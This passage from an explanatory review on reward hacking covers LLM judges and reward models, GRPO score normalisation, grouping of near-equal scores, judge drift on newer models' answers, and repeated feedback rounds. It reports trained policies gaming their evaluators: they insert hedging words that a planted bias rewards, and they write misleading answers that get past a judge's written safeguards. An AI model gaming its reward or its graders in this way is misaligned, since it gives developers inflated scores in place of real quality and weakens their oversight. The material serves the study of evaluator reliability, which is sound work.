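A likely explanation is that the ordinary judges had faults the reference judge did not share, so when a policy exploited them, the reference score fell and exposed the problem. A judge that had learned the reference judge's way of reasoning would also have learned its faults, and the same answers would fool both. If this is right, better training brought the judge's scores closer to the reference judge's but not closer to true quality. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used only one reference judge. If they had relied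 on its scores without reading the answers, the reasoning judges would have seemed to succeed.

### Grouping near-equal scores

Overrated answers need not be worthless to do damage. A policy can also learn from small, meaningless differences between good answers, and a common training method magnifies them. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues used, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and converts their scores into

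(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 5.00 and four score 5.01, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives −1 and +1. Four scores of 0 and four of 10 give the same values. The training therefore pushes the policy equally hard in both cases, even if the 0.01 difference comes only from a turn of phrase.

The score grouping described earlier gives answers the same score when the reward model cannot reliably separate them. It is meant to remove the first kind of difference. If all eight answers fall into one group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping improves the policy as well as the evaluator's specificity.

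In their first experiment, they planted a fault by training reward models on two kinds of preference pair. In the first kind, only the preferred answer followed the user's precise instructions. In the second, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Hedging pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in the other.

Even a small share of hedging pairs can have a large influence, because hedging is the only clue to their labels and always points the same way.

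Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they hedged heavily and lost much of what they had learned about the task. With 10%, they still lost some accuracy, with less obvious hedging. Policies trained on grouped scores hedged modestly more but kept their performance on the task in both versions. One prompt was a riddle that the policy answered with "a casino". After 112 training steps, the policy trained on raw scores was inserting "possibly" into clause after clause. The policy trained on grouped scores had settled on a plain answer by step 64 and did not change it.

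Clipping, a simpler remedy that cuts off extreme scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly at 20%. The researchers suggest that when the reward for hedging is large, clipping removes some of the reward for doing the task.

The second experiment used four existing reward models (the two Skywork models, ArmoRM and GRM). The researchers used each one to train Llama 3.1 8B policies with two strengths of drift penalty, then tested the policies on precise instructions, school-level word problems and competition mathematics. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and grouped scores. Grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the other 14 showed no clear change.

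The absence of clear losses is weaker evidence than it seems, because each average came from three training runs. A single failed run lowers the average but also raises the standard deviation, which makes a loss harder to establish. In one mathematics comparison, for example, one of the runs with the newer Skywork model and grouped scores collapsed and began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Runs with raw scores collapsed in the same way, and more often. Grouping also lengthened training by about 15%, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that it may slow learning enough to lower a policy's best performance.

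Grouping can only remove score differences that are small on the reward model's own scale. For the older Skywork model, the researchers treated scores within 10 points as potentially equal. The model scored two correct answers, the Wimbledon champions Djokovic and Farah, 18 points apart, so they would still fall into different groups. An answer that the evaluator overrates by a wide margin also stays at the top.

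### Judges trained on older models' answers

Even when no model is being trained against a judge, the answers it grades will change as developers release new models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect of this change on judges. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, released between September 2024 and March 2025, which solved 42% to 50%.

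Each test pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model's style. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. The researchers trained three judges on assessments written by GPT-4o. The table shows results for the versions trained with DPO, which here teaches the judge to favour assessments that lead to the right verdict over those that lead to the wrong one. All figures are percentage points.

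| Judge | Change in accuracy from older to newer models' answers | Gain on newer answers from training on them from scratch | Gain on newer answers from continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

All three judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. The loss seems to come mostly from the mismatch between the answers they trained on and the answers they judged, rather than from newer answers being harder to judge. Adding the first two columns shows that each judge trained on newer answers was 1.2 to 2.7 points more accurate on them than its counterpart was on the older answers it had trained on. But by the same calculation, training on newer answers recovered at most half of the loss for two of the three judges that only imitated good assessments.

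In continued training, the judge that had learned from older answers made one pass through the newer ones. This recovered about half of the available gain for Llama, over four fifths for Mistral and all of it for Ministral. Performance on older answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since each test had 2,500 pairs.

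On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, judges lost less accuracy on newer answers, at most 1.8 points. New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. In mathematics, judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to familiar questions, and the largest judge had the largest drops. Some of what the judges learned was evidently about particular problems rather than how to check a solution.

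Singh and colleagues did not train the newer models to score well with these judges, so their results measure the effect of ordinary progress in models. Training a policy against a judge could reduce the judge's reliability far more.

### Do repeated rounds close the gap?

A developer can respond to reward hacking by collecting the answers that the evaluator overrated, labelling them correctly, retraining the evaluator on them and then training the policy again. Whether this closes the gap between score and quality depends partly on how strongly the policy is optimised against the evaluator.

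Suppose the 1% of answers that are overrated in the opening example fall into ten unrelated kinds, each 0.1% of all answers, and each round of feedback eliminates one kind.

| Rounds completed | Overrated answers left | Worthless winner among 100 answers | Worthless winner among 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

Nine rounds make the evaluator much safer for a developer who keeps choosing from 100 answers, but a developer who moves to 1,000 in the meantime faces a 63% risk again. When the share of answers that the evaluator overrates is small, the risk depends on that share multiplied by the number of answers. To keep the risk from rising, the share has to shrink as fast as the number of answers grows.

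Real feedback could do better than this, because labels on one kind of overrated answer may help the evaluator recognise others. It could also do worse if retraining introduces new errors, as when training on constructed pairs made reward models penalise lists.

The evidence so far suggests that fixing an evaluator's known faults tends to leave others for the next model to exploit. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on its known faults, the next policy mostly exploited new ones. Fein and colleagues found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five strong reward models despite earlier work to remove them. They also found previously unreported biases, including a preference for the style of particular models. Liu and colleagues wrote safeguards into the judge's instructions after seeing misleading answers in a pilot study, but the policies got past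 them. Several further revisions of the reference judge's instructions did not stop the policies either.

Repeated feedback could still work. Changing a judge's instructions differs from retraining it, and Baldo and colleagues' result does not show what many more rounds would do. A fair test would restart the policy from the same point after every round and check its answers against reliable labels. If feedback is making the judge more accurate, true quality should reach a higher peak and begin to decline later each time. If each round only replaces some of the judge's errors with others, the decline should begin after about the same amount of training, with a new kind of overrated answer each time.

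Those labels have to come from someone who isn't fooled by the new answers. More scores from gpt-oss-120b would have taught the smaller judges to reward misleading answers more reliably, and hurried human raters might have made similar mistakes. Experts with time to check are expensive, so it matters which answers they see. In the opening example, 200 randomly chosen answers would include about two overrated ones. If the experts instead checked the winner from each of 200 batches of 100, about 127 of those winners would be overrated.
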